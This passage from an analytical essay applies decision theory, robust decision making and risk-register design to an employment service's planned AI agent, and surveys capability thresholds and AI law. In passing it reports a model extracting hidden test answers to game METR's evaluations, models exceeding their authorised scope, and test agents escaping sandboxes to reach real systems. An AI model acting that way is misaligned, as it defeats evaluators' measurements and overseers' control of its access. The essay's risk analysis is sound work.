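For simplicity, p is the same for both kinds of deployment, and staging only limits how many people a mistake can reach.

### What the usual rules recommend

The expected value of an option is the average of its payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. This is 20 − 1,020p for full deployment and 10 − 160p for staged permissions. Full deployment is therefore best when p is below 1.2%, staged permissions are best between 1.2% and 6.3%, and no deployment is best above 6.3%.

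The two estimates fall on either side of the 1.2% line. At 0.6%, full deployment is worth 13.9 and staged permissions 9.0. At 4.3%, full deployment is worth −23.9 and staged permissions 3.1. So the assumption about dependence decides the matter. (The 2% limit that the service used earlier is roughly where full deployment becomes worse than nothing. That was a sensible limit when those were the only two options, but a third option makes it too lenient.)

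Two older rules do not use probabilities. Maximin, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes here are −1,000, −150 and 0, so the service would not deploy the agent.

Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between an option's payoff and the best payoff available in the same circumstances. If harm occurs, the best choice is no deployment, and the regret is 1,000 for full deployment and 150 for staged permissions. If no harm occurs, the best choice is full deployment, and the regret is 10 for staged permissions and 20 for no deployment. The largest regret is therefore 1,000 for full deployment, 150 for staged permissions and 20 for no deployment, so this rule also leads to no deployment.

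Neither rule uses p, so both would keep the agent switched off even if the chance of harm were one in a billion, which would make full deployment worth almost exactly 20.

### Whether every risk needs a number

An assessor who wants a single probability can average the two estimates. With equal weights, p is 2.45% and staged permissions are best, at 6.1. The weights are a judgement, but they need only be rough, because staged permissions remain best as long as the assessor thinks a shared cause is more than 15% likely. Full deployment is worse than staged permissions by 27 if the steps share a cause, whereas staged permissions are worse by less than 5 if the steps are independent.

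Others think that nobody knows enough to justify such an average. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, illustrates this view before rejecting it. A stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to see why the probability that the next object will be toothpaste should be 54% rather than 18% or 91%. Elga quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who calls imprecise probabilities "the proper response to unspecific evidence". An imprecise probability is a set of probabilities, often a range such as 10% to 80%. Zanotti and colleagues see a similar problem with general-purpose AI. It was easy to foresee that someone would trick such a system into writing malware, but unclear how to assign that a probability before wide release.

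The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes Daniel Ellsberg's experiment, which supports the distinction. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability for blue fits both choices, because the first implies that blue is less likely than red and the second that it is more likely. A range of probabilities for blue from zero to two-thirds, together with a dislike of unknown odds, fits both. An assessor might likewise treat a 5% failure rate measured in thousands of tests differently from a guess of 5%.

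A range of probabilities can also settle part of a decision. Staged permissions are better than no deployment at every p from 0.6% to 4.3%, so the managers can rule out the latter without agreeing on a single value of p. They still have to choose between full and staged deployment.

Elga objects that nobody has satisfactorily explained how to act on a range of probabilities. He imagines two bets, offered one after the other, on whether it will rain. The first loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whatever the weather. But someone whose probability of rain is 10% to 80% could refuse the first bet because rain might be 70% likely, and then refuse the second because it might be only 20% likely. Elga considers it irrational to refuse both. Betting according to the midpoint of the range, 45%,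 would prevent this, but he thinks it defeats the purpose of using a range, because it is odd for evidence that doesn't support a probability of exactly 45% to support betting as if it did.

This could happen to the service. Suppose an insurer offers a policy that costs 15 and pays 1,020 if the agent does serious harm, and that money could make up for the harm. Full deployment with this policy gains 5 whether or not harm occurs. The finance department refuses the policy because it puts the chance of harm at only 0.6%. The safety team then refuses full deployment because it puts the chance at 4.3%. Both figures are within the range, but together the departments have turned down a certain gain. An organisation that records probabilities as ranges should therefore review connected decisions together.

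According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chandler and, separately, Sahlin and Weirich replied to Elga's argument by pointing out that one kind of rule for imprecise probabilities does forbid refusing both bets. Elga acknowledged this in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012).

One such rule has the bettor think ahead and judge each option by its lowest expected value within the range. If she took the first bet, she would also take the second, because together they guarantee $5. If she refused the first, she would refuse the second, because its expected value could be as low as −$7.50. Her first choice is therefore between a certain $5 and nothing, so she takes both bets.

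Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue instead that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that someone with imprecise probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. The dispute continues, and Grilo (2026) defends Elga's side in a post named after Elga's paper. The replies to Elga seem good enough to let an assessor use ranges, but not to let the assessor pick a convenient figure from the range each time.

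A range can be so wide that no evidence will narrow it. Suppose the overload experiment produces a result that is nine times as likely if the steps share a cause as if they don't. An assessor who thought a shared cause 10% to 90% likely should now think it 50% to 99% likely. Every value in that range is above 15%, so staged permissions are the best choice, and the assessor doesn't need to pick a single probability. But an assessor who began with 0% to 100%, to be as modest as possible, would have to keep that range whatever the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this belief inertia. An assessor who wants to learn from a test has to exclude the extremes beforehand.

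Critics also point out that the ends of a range can be as arbitrary as a single number. This is true of the service's range, which comes from two particular models. However, to rule out the option of not deploying, the managers only need good reason to think that p is below 6.3%, so they do not need exact ends.

### Testing a plan against many futures

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making for deep uncertainty, in which the parties to a decision do not know or cannot agree on the model of the system or the probabilities in it. The method starts with the plans instead of the probabilities. A robust plan does well compared with the alternatives over a wide range of plausible futures, even if it is not the best in any of them. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes describe the aim as choosing actions today that will be consistent with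 our long-term interests, which does not require forecasting the long term.

The procedure has four steps, which the analysts repeat until the people deciding are satisfied:

1. List the options, the goals and the uncertainties.
2. Run every option through a model under many different sets of assumptions.
3. Find which conditions separate the futures in which an option fails from those in which it succeeds.
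4. Revise the options to deal with those conditions, and compare what the revisions cost with what they gain.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how this worked for a water agency in Southern California. The agency's 25-year plan, made in 2005, ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures and counted it as failing if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. It failed in nearly 120. A combination of three conditions, each of which did little damage alone, explained most of the failures: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it reaching the groundwater, and a larger than expected effect of climate change on imported water.

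The agency's managers then asked what they had to do at once and what could wait. RAND kept the same early investments but added a check every five years, with corrective action if the gap between supply and demand grew too large. This alone reduced the number of failures to about 30. Adding some early improvements to recycling and dry-year storage reduced it to 25. These counts show which plan depends less on favorable conditions, but they are not probabilities, because nobody claimed that the 200 futures were equally likely.

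The employment service can do the same on a small scale. In the first round, full deployment fails whenever the steps share a cause. The managers therefore add an option from the earlier comparison of safeguards, which is to give the agent full permissions but limit users to the number staff can supervise. The limit reduces p to 0.02% if the steps are independent and to 0.7% if overload is the shared cause. Suppose it also reduces the benefit from 20 to 12, while the possible loss stays at 1,000. The managers also add a future in which the shared cause is something else, such as badly designed menus, so the limit does not help.

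| Expected value | Steps are independent | Overload is the shared cause | Something else is the shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | 13.9 | −23.9 | −23.9 |
| Full permissions, limited users | 11.8 | 4.9 | −31.5 |
| Staged permissions | 9.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| No deployment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Limiting the users is better than staging permissions in the first two futures but disastrous in the third. Staging is best only in the third, though it is never more than 5 below the best option. If the managers are confident that overload is the only plausible shared cause, they should limit the users. Otherwise, staging is the more robust choice.

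The next round tests staged permissions, which depend on the loss staying at 150. With p at 4.3%, they become worse than nothing once the loss exceeds about 220. The loss could grow that large if the agent passed a weekend's applications to the mail server before staff suspended it. The managers might then revise the plan so that applications wait in a queue that staff can empty, and test the queue before the launch.

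Working backwards in this way can change a political argument. When the US Congress considered renewing a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance in 2007, two government bodies estimated that it would cost taxpayers money, assuming that without it a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. Lempert and colleagues varied 17 assumptions and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of a very large attack and how much Congress would pay the uninsured. The guarantee saved money at almost any level of compensation above zero. Opponents who relied on the cost estimate now had to defend the assumption that Congress would pay the uninsured nothing.

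Both success stories come from the method's developers, so they are not an independent test of it. Analysts still have to decide which futures to include, and leaving out the column with the badly designed menus would have changed the service's choice. There is also no single agreed measure of robustness. In *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012) examine how the choice of criterion affects climate strategy. A small organisation with two options and a well-measured risk would do better to calculate expected values.

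Robust decision making can also suit Risk A. If the service counts picks per appearance on a list, the minority group's share of top places stays between 19.7% and 20% whatever weight the system gives to past picks. The service can therefore make this change without first measuring that weight precisely, provided that the change is cheap and the records of appearances are reliable.

### Precaution and the benefits it gives up

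The precautionary principle has many versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992, which *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) reproduces in part, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental hazards. This version is fairly mild, because an assessor still has to show that a measure is worth its cost. A stronger version puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the risky action and, if read strictly, comes close to maximin.

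Critics object that precaution ignores forgone benefits. The objection is clearly right about maximin, which would still lead to no deployment if full deployment gained two million instead of 20. Minimax regret is less extreme because it counts a missed benefit as a loss. It would lead to staged permissions once the benefit of full deployment exceeded 150.

The value of zero for no deployment may also be too high. Job seekers who cannot use the service's agent may turn to private ones, which could make the same mistakes with less supervision. Suppose the assessor therefore revises the worst outcome of no deployment to −200, and assumes that people who have the service's agent do not use private ones. The same maximin rule would then lead to staged permissions, whose worst outcome is −150.

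Defenders of precaution can answer that the problem comes from applying caution to outcomes, however unlikely, and apply it to the probabilities instead. Elga describes such a rule by Gärdenfors and Sahlin, in which the decision-maker considers only sufficiently reliable probability distributions and chooses the option with the highest minimum expected value. With the service's two estimates, those minimums are −23.9 for full deployment, 3.1 for staged permissions and 0 for no deployment, so the service would stage the permissions.

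This rule can still forbid deployment. Given the average probabilities of the separate steps, p could be as high as 10%, at which staged permissions are worth −6. A manager who considered 10% a reliable possibility would keep the agent switched off. Critics and defenders would then disagree about the evidence for 10%, which is easier to discuss than whether they are for or against precaution.

The case for precaution is strongest when a harm cannot be undone. In an expected value calculation, gains in other years can offset a loss this year, but later gains do not restore a lake that has permanently turned to algae. In *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, Lempert and Collins (2007) used a simple simulation in which people benefit from polluting a lake, but the damage may be irreversible beyond some unknown level of pollution. They compared maximising expected value, precaution,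 and three versions of robustness: giving up some performance to depend less on assumptions, doing acceptably in many futures, and keeping options open. The three versions led to similar strategies. Lempert and Collins conclude that these robust approaches capture the spirit of precaution while addressing some of its shortcomings, and they prefer robustness to maximising expected value when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough options.

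For the service, this is a stronger reason to introduce the agent in stages than to keep it switched off. A wrongly sent application can permanently lose someone a job, but the service can still prevent the next one by withdrawing the agent's permission. When a developer publishes the learned values of an AI model, nobody can recall the files once others have copied them, so there are better grounds for demanding evidence of safety before publication.

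### The value of waiting

Waiting is useful if the service will learn something that could change its choice. Suppose the overload experiment takes half a year and will show which estimate is right, and that the managers now consider both equally likely. Afterwards they would choose full deployment if p is 0.6% and staged permissions if it is 4.3%, for an average expected value of 8.5 a year. Without the experiment, their best choice is staged permissions, with an expected value of 6.1 a year. The table shows the total expected values over five years, without discounting.

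| Plan | Expected value over five years |
|---|---|
| Staged permissions throughout, no experiment | 30.4 |
| No deployment during the experiment, then choose | 38.3 |
| Staged permissions during the experiment, then choose | 41.3 |
| Full deployment during the experiment, then choose | 35.8 |
| Full deployment with no way back | −25.0 |

Waiting to find out with the agent switched off is better than never finding out, but granting its permissions in stages while waiting is better still. The last two rows show how much reversibility matters. Both start with full deployment, which is a poor choice, but in one the service can reverse it after six months. Reversing the decision prevents later harm but does not undo the harm people have already suffered.

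The classic economic treatment of this idea is Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility* (1974), which *On Precautionary Policies* cites. Developing a piece of wilderness today removes the chance to decide differently after learning more, so that loss should be counted as a cost of development. I. J. Good proved a related result in 1967, which is roughly that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone with precise probabilities.

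The result is less secure for imprecise probabilities, because learning something can widen the range of probabilities, an effect philosophers call dilation. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and says only that it landed heads if, and only if, some obscure statement is true. If the listener has no idea whether the statement is true, the probability of heads goes from one-half to anything between zero and one. Dilation is unlikely to affect the overload experiment, which directly compares two models, but a vague warning from another agency could leave the managers less sure than before.

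The table assumes that the service can withdraw permissions for free, which may be true in the first month. Later, the staff who used to help people write applications may have left, and employers may have built their own systems around the agent's format. If moving from full to staged deployment cost 60 after half a year, the value of starting with full deployment would fall from 35.8 to 5.8. Staging has the same weakness if each small extension of the permissions removes more of the old procedure. It stays reversible only if the service pays to keep an alternative, such as trained staff and a contract it can end. The managers also have to set in advance the conditions for extending or withdrawing permissions, which the next section covers.

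For a system that is already running, waiting for evidence means leaving it on. In the version of Risk A where only picks count, a manager who asks for two more years of data after the first year accepts that the group will lose another third of its remaining visibility. The cautious choice is therefore to act early on Risk A, where the harm grows during the wait, and to hold back on Risk B, where the harm cannot start without a new permission.

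## Recording the risk and setting conditions for reassessment

The managers now plan to give the agent its permissions in stages and to change how the ranking system learns from employers' picks. Both decisions depend on assumptions that may stop being true after the people who made them have changed jobs. The obvious place to record those assumptions is the risk register, which still lists Risk B as "not applicable". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists recording, reporting, monitoring and review among the activities that most standards attach to every step of risk management, but leaves them out of its survey to keep the scope manageable.

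### Eight fields in place of "not applicable"

The service can keep the ordinary columns of its register and add eight fields for both kinds of risk. Suppose the assessor fills them in during May 2026.

| Field | Risk A: a minority group loses visibility | Risk B: an application nobody authorised |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Employers pick members of the group slightly less often, and the system learns from the picks | An agent treats a question as an instruction, the consent check passes the application, and a recruiter phones the applicant's manager |
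| Unmet preconditions | None | (1) The service's agent has permission to send, or (2) private agents can run a whole job search and use the service's website |
| Indicator | The group's share of top-ten places when each month's model ranks the same 1,000 saved profiles | (1) A nightly attempt to send a dummy application; (2) the longest task that public AI agents complete with 80% reliability |
| Trigger | Below 19.2% | (1) Anyone requests the permission, or the dummy application goes out; (2) 2.4 hours |
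| Time needed to prepare | Three months | Six months |
| Agreed action | Train the system on picks per appearance | (1) Block sending until the overload experiment and a test of the queue are complete; (2) make job seekers confirm each application by text message |
| Owner | Head of the ranking team | The manager who can suspend the agent |
| Review date | 1 June 2026, then monthly | 1 June 2026, then monthly |

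An entry of "None" under unmet preconditions means that the harm may already be under way. The trigger for Risk A allows for the time the remedy takes. Suppose the service will not accept a share below 18%. In the version of the small model where only picks count, the share falls by about 0.3 percentage points a month. It would fall 0.9 points during the three months of preparation, and 0.3 more if the fall began just after a reading. The trigger is therefore 18 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 19.2%. If the service waited until the share reached 18%, the share would be about 17.1% by the time the new training took effect.

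However, the system has been running for three years, and in both versions of the small model the group's share is well below 19.2% by that point. If either version is right, the first reading will already be past the trigger, and the head of the ranking team will have to start work that day.

Risk B can arise by two routes. The service controls the first and can refuse the permission until the preparations are complete. The second is that other companies improve their agents, which the service cannot prevent, so it needs an early signal for that route. The likelihood column should contain the estimate of 0.6% to 4.3% and state that it applies to the first year of full deployment.

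Somebody also has to test whether a precondition is still unmet. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents under test in supposedly closed environments reached the systems of real organisations, so a precondition such as access to outside systems can be met while everyone believes it is not. The nightly check therefore tries to send something, because an assessor who only read the list of permissions would miss a second route through the mail server.

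After one of those incidents, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds its authorised scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a rate of 48% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Such a test is a better indicator for Risk B than a test of skill, because it measures what the agent does with its access. But if the test had 100 cases, a result of 0% would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 3%, by the rule of three. Job seekers will also give an agent other kinds of difficult task.

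When the service's own agent goes live, its owner has to rewrite the row, because Risk B then becomes an ordinary risk with its preconditions met. The new row needs conditions for widening and withdrawing the permissions:

- The service may widen them only if no more than 40 of the 100 overloaded test sessions get past the safeguards. The two models of Risk B predict about 60 and about 20, so chance alone would produce the wrong conclusion less than once in 10,000 experiments.
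- It accepts no new users while the agent is sending more than 400 applications a week, the number staff can read.
- The owner withdraws the permission on the same day if an unauthorised application reaches an employer, and restores it only after somebody has found the cause.

The first condition covers only overload, so the service should widen the permissions gradually even after a good result.

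### How often to look

When other people control a precondition, the right interval between reviews depends on how fast the indicator moves and how long the response takes. The indicator in the second route comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 80% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed 80% of the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and the agent may be much faster. METR gives each agent over a hundred software tasks, fits a curve relating success to task length, and finds where the curve crosses 80%.

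Suppose a thorough job search takes a placement officer eight hours, and the assessor expects many job seekers to use private agents once these can do the same with 80% reliability. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, to its chart. The assessor takes the model's 80% horizon to be 3.1 hours and assumes that the horizon doubles every four months. The time until it reaches eight hours is then

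t = 4 × log₂(8 / 3.1) = 5.5 months

so the precondition would be met in late October. A yearly review would next look in May 2027, when the horizon would be almost 25 hours and the service would be more than six months late. Even starting work on the day of the first reading would be slightly too late, because the preparations take six months.

The trigger therefore has to be well below the level that matters. If H is that level, L the time needed to prepare, I the interval between readings and D the doubling time, the trigger is

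h = H × 2^(−(L + I) / D)

| Interval between readings | Trigger for a level of eight hours, with six months to prepare |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.4 hours |
| 3 months | 1.7 hours |
| 6 months | 1 hour |
| 12 months | 21 minutes |

Someone who reviews only once a year can still be ready in time, but would have to act when agents could reliably do only 21-minute tasks. Many of those early preparations would prove unnecessary, because trends change over eighteen months. Monthly readings let the service wait for better evidence. Here all four triggers are below 3.1 hours, so the assessor should have started before May.

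The owner should reopen a risk's row, without waiting for the next scheduled review, whenever the system gets a new permission, a new underlying model or a new supplier, because any of these can change the risk suddenly.

### What the extrapolation can support

The 5.5-month figure is less exact than it looks, partly because its starting value is uncertain. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads METR's chart as showing about four hours for the same model, which would leave only four months. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours at 50% reliability. At a doubling time of four months, going from 5 to 66 hours would take about 15 months.

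The trend also depends on the tasks. When METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks and new testing software in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The trend can also change with how evaluators treat cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in METR's (2026) tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts. METR does not measure every model, so an assessor should not interpret a missing measurement as a lack of progress.

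A more basic problem is that the tasks are unlike a job search. METR acknowledges that they are mostly self-contained software tasks with clear criteria for success, and expects horizons to vary greatly between fields. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers, because the tasks are contrived and the human comparison group was small and biased. That seems too strong for an indicator used only to prompt a closer look, but his criticism is a good reason not to treat eight hours on METR's scale as eight hours of a placement officer's work.

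Figures from inside AI companies support this caution. Naam estimates that models complete real tasks with 80% reliability only when the tasks are no longer than about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. The rate also varied by type of work. It was lowest, at 25%, for writing code that serves models to users, and highest, at 79%, for monitoring training runs.

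| Assumptions | Time from the reading to eight hours at 80% reliability |
|---|---|
| 3.1 hours, doubling every 4 months | 5.5 months |
| 4 hours (Naam's reading), doubling every 4 months | 4 months |
| 3.1 hours, doubling every 165 days (METR's older tasks) | 7.4 months |
| 16 minutes (Naam's estimate for OpenAI), doubling every 4 months | 20 months |

The last row may still be too short, because Naam finds that the horizon for real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would suggest. OpenAI's own success rates lead to a different estimate. If the odds of success on the four-to-eight-hour tasks kept rising as they did from March to October, the success rate would reach 80% after about 11 more months. This is a crude extrapolation from two points, but it also falls within a yearly interval.

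On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published newer measurements for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. METR's best-known figures are for 50% reliability, so the report does not prove that the 80% horizon has passed eight hours, but it gives the service no reason to be less vigilant.

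The models did much worse on work that needs judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. Filling in application forms is easy to check, but deciding whether a vacancy suits somebody takes judgment. Private agents might therefore learn to send applications long before they learn which ones to send. That would be worse for Risk B than if they could do neither.

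The 80% standard may be too demanding. It is set at the reliability people would want from an agent, but an agent that usually fails can still do harm if thousands of job seekers try it. The service could measure the precondition more directly by giving a commercial agent 50 job searches with dummy accounts every month and counting how many it completes, well or badly. METR's figures would then be an outside signal that the result may soon change.

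### Britain's separate lists for sudden and slow risks

The UK government used to record sudden and chronic risks together and now records them separately. In August 2023 it removed chronic risks, including climate change and artificial intelligence, from its National Risk Register, as Owen (2023) reported in *Climate change dropped from government risk register*. In July 2025 it covered them in a new document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*.

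The UK government published its current register, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), in July. It covers acute risks, which its companion, the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), defines as discrete events that need an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. The register includes 95 acute risks, counting 8 linked scenarios, and officials place most of them on a matrix of likelihood and impact. Chronic risks are continuous challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life.

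The analysis of 26 chronic risks gives no probabilities, because its developers consider probabilistic assessment less effective for systemic harms that last for years. They describe the present state of each risk from the literature, use scenarios and workshops to explore how it might develop, and then map which chronic and acute risks affect each other. An organisation can repeat part of this by choosing several chronic risks, writing a short scenario in which they combine, and following the consequences from one year ahead to twenty.

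When acute and chronic risks are on separate lists, the connections between them could easily be missed. The government therefore requires whoever is responsible for an acute risk to provide evidence, at every update, of how chronic risks appear in it, interact with it and make it worse. The employment service could adopt this rule with little extra work. If its register has an entry for a discrimination lawsuit, the owner of that entry would have to state how the latest reading for Risk A affects the chance of one.

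The government also rates the likelihood of malicious acts over two years, rather than the five it uses for accidents and natural hazards, because malicious threats change faster. This is sensible for planning but makes the shared matrix harder to read, since a 5% chance over two years (about 2.5% a year) appears at the same height as a 5% chance over five years (about 1% a year).

The division between acute and chronic risks works less well for harms that are sudden but cannot happen yet. In February 2026, a parliamentary question asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered for the government that the 2025 register refers to AI as a chronic risk and that the chronic analysis covers it. But a loss of control could be a discrete emergency, which is how the government defines an acute risk.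 Its main distinguishing feature may be an unmet precondition, which neither category records. A field for preconditions would let officials keep such a scenario in the acute list without claiming to know its likelihood over the next five years.

Acute and chronic risks are also reviewed at different intervals. Since the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), officials have reassessed acute risks more regularly as circumstances change. The chronic risk analysis is a snapshot, and ministers plan the next one before the end of the current Parliament, which could be as late as 2029. A four-year gap may be acceptable for demographic change, but it would be much too long for AI if nobody monitored the risks in between.

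### Thresholds at AI developers

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which an AI developer has decided in advance to add safeguards or reconsider how it releases its model. Sixteen developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and many have since published frameworks with thresholds. Jackson and colleagues connect the idea to the bans on chemical weapons and landmines, whose supporters hold that some risks are intolerable whatever the benefits.

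A developer's models can move quickly from one risk level to the next, as OpenAI's did in cybersecurity. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. In September, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra its first "Critical" model. A review every January would not have caught either change until the following year. Reaching a threshold does not necessarily prevent release, since OpenAI still released Astra, first to a limited set of organisations and then more widely.

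Thresholds are useful because they let people decide what to do before the pressure to release a finished product begins. They also require no record of past harm, so they suit events that have never happened. But a company that sets its own threshold can also change what it has committed to do when that threshold is reached. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its policy of February 2026 dropped that pledge, and *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a Semafor report from the same month, explains that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

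There is a serious argument for the change, because a careful company that pauses alone may only hand the lead to a careless one. However, outsiders can then no longer rely on the pause, especially during a close race, when they would most want it. The employment service has no such competitor, but its managers will also feel pressure when a trigger is inconvenient. They could agree that nobody may change a trigger or its action without approval from outside the project, and that no change applies to a reading already taken.

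Even when a threshold stays the same, people may disagree about whether a model has reached it. One of Anthropic's thresholds is AI speeding up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, and the company plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring by then. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in August that it did not believe its models had reached this threshold, then gave METR 11 weeks inside the company to examine the claim. METR estimated that, as of October, Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks the threshold has already been crossed.

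Part of this disagreement can come from whether the definition counts only the speed-up caused by AI. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If progress is twice as fast overall, AI alone makes it about 1.8 times as fast, which is just short of the threshold of 2, while counting every cause puts it exactly at the threshold. METR's range is wide enough to include both answers, and outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

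Before taking a reading, the owner should use the register to define the quantity and the baseline, name who measures it, and set out what happens when the uncertainty range includes the trigger. For a harm that is hard to reverse, the owner should act as soon as the upper end of the range reaches the trigger. This will cause some false alarms, so it suits a modest action, such as starting an experiment, better than a drastic one, such as closing a service.

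The main objection to capability thresholds is that they measure capability rather than risk. Jackson and colleagues want risk models to go beyond isolated measures of capability and represent how harm comes about through people and institutions. In Risk B, for example, the limit on users makes serious harm less likely without changing what the agent can do. The risk could also rise, even if the agent gained no new abilities, if recruiters began phoning applicants' managers more often.

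The objection is correct, but thresholds are still useful. A capability is often one of the preconditions of a harm, and a trigger for reassessment only has to show that a precondition is close to being met. A system below the threshold is not necessarily safe, and the threshold alone should not decide whether it is released. Reaching the threshold should start a new risk estimate that includes access, safeguards and exposure.

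### What the law requires

Some developers now have a legal duty to assess risks that have not yet caused harm. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including risks from both developing and using the models. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so gradual harm can count.

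The Code of Practice gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories define measurable risk tiers, including at least one their model has not reached, and estimate when it will reach that tier. They also carry out lighter evaluations at set points, which can depend on time, training or what the model has access to. This is close to a register with preconditions and triggers. However, Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code requires systemic risk modelling with "state of the art" methods but does not define them, and that there is no consensus on what they are.

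California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and to review it at least once a year. Normally every three months, they must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. This definition excludes harm that builds up across incidents, however large the total. A developer whose models change as quickly as OpenAI's did in 2026 would need to review its framework more than once a year.

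New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It largely follows the Californian law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of the 15 days California generally allows.

The employment service does not develop frontier models, so neither state's law would apply to it. If it were in the EU, its ranking system would probably count as high-risk under the AI Act, because that category includes systems for recruitment and selection. Article 9 requires providers of such systems to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, consider foreseeable misuse, and update the assessment throughout the system's life. Once the upgrade is in the plan, it is foreseeable that an agent could apply without permission, so recording that risk as "not applicable" would be hard to defend.

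The EU has postponed these duties, and those for recruitment systems now begin on 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The service can record that date in its register with the other preconditions. If the assessment and its documentation take a year, work has to start by December 2026.
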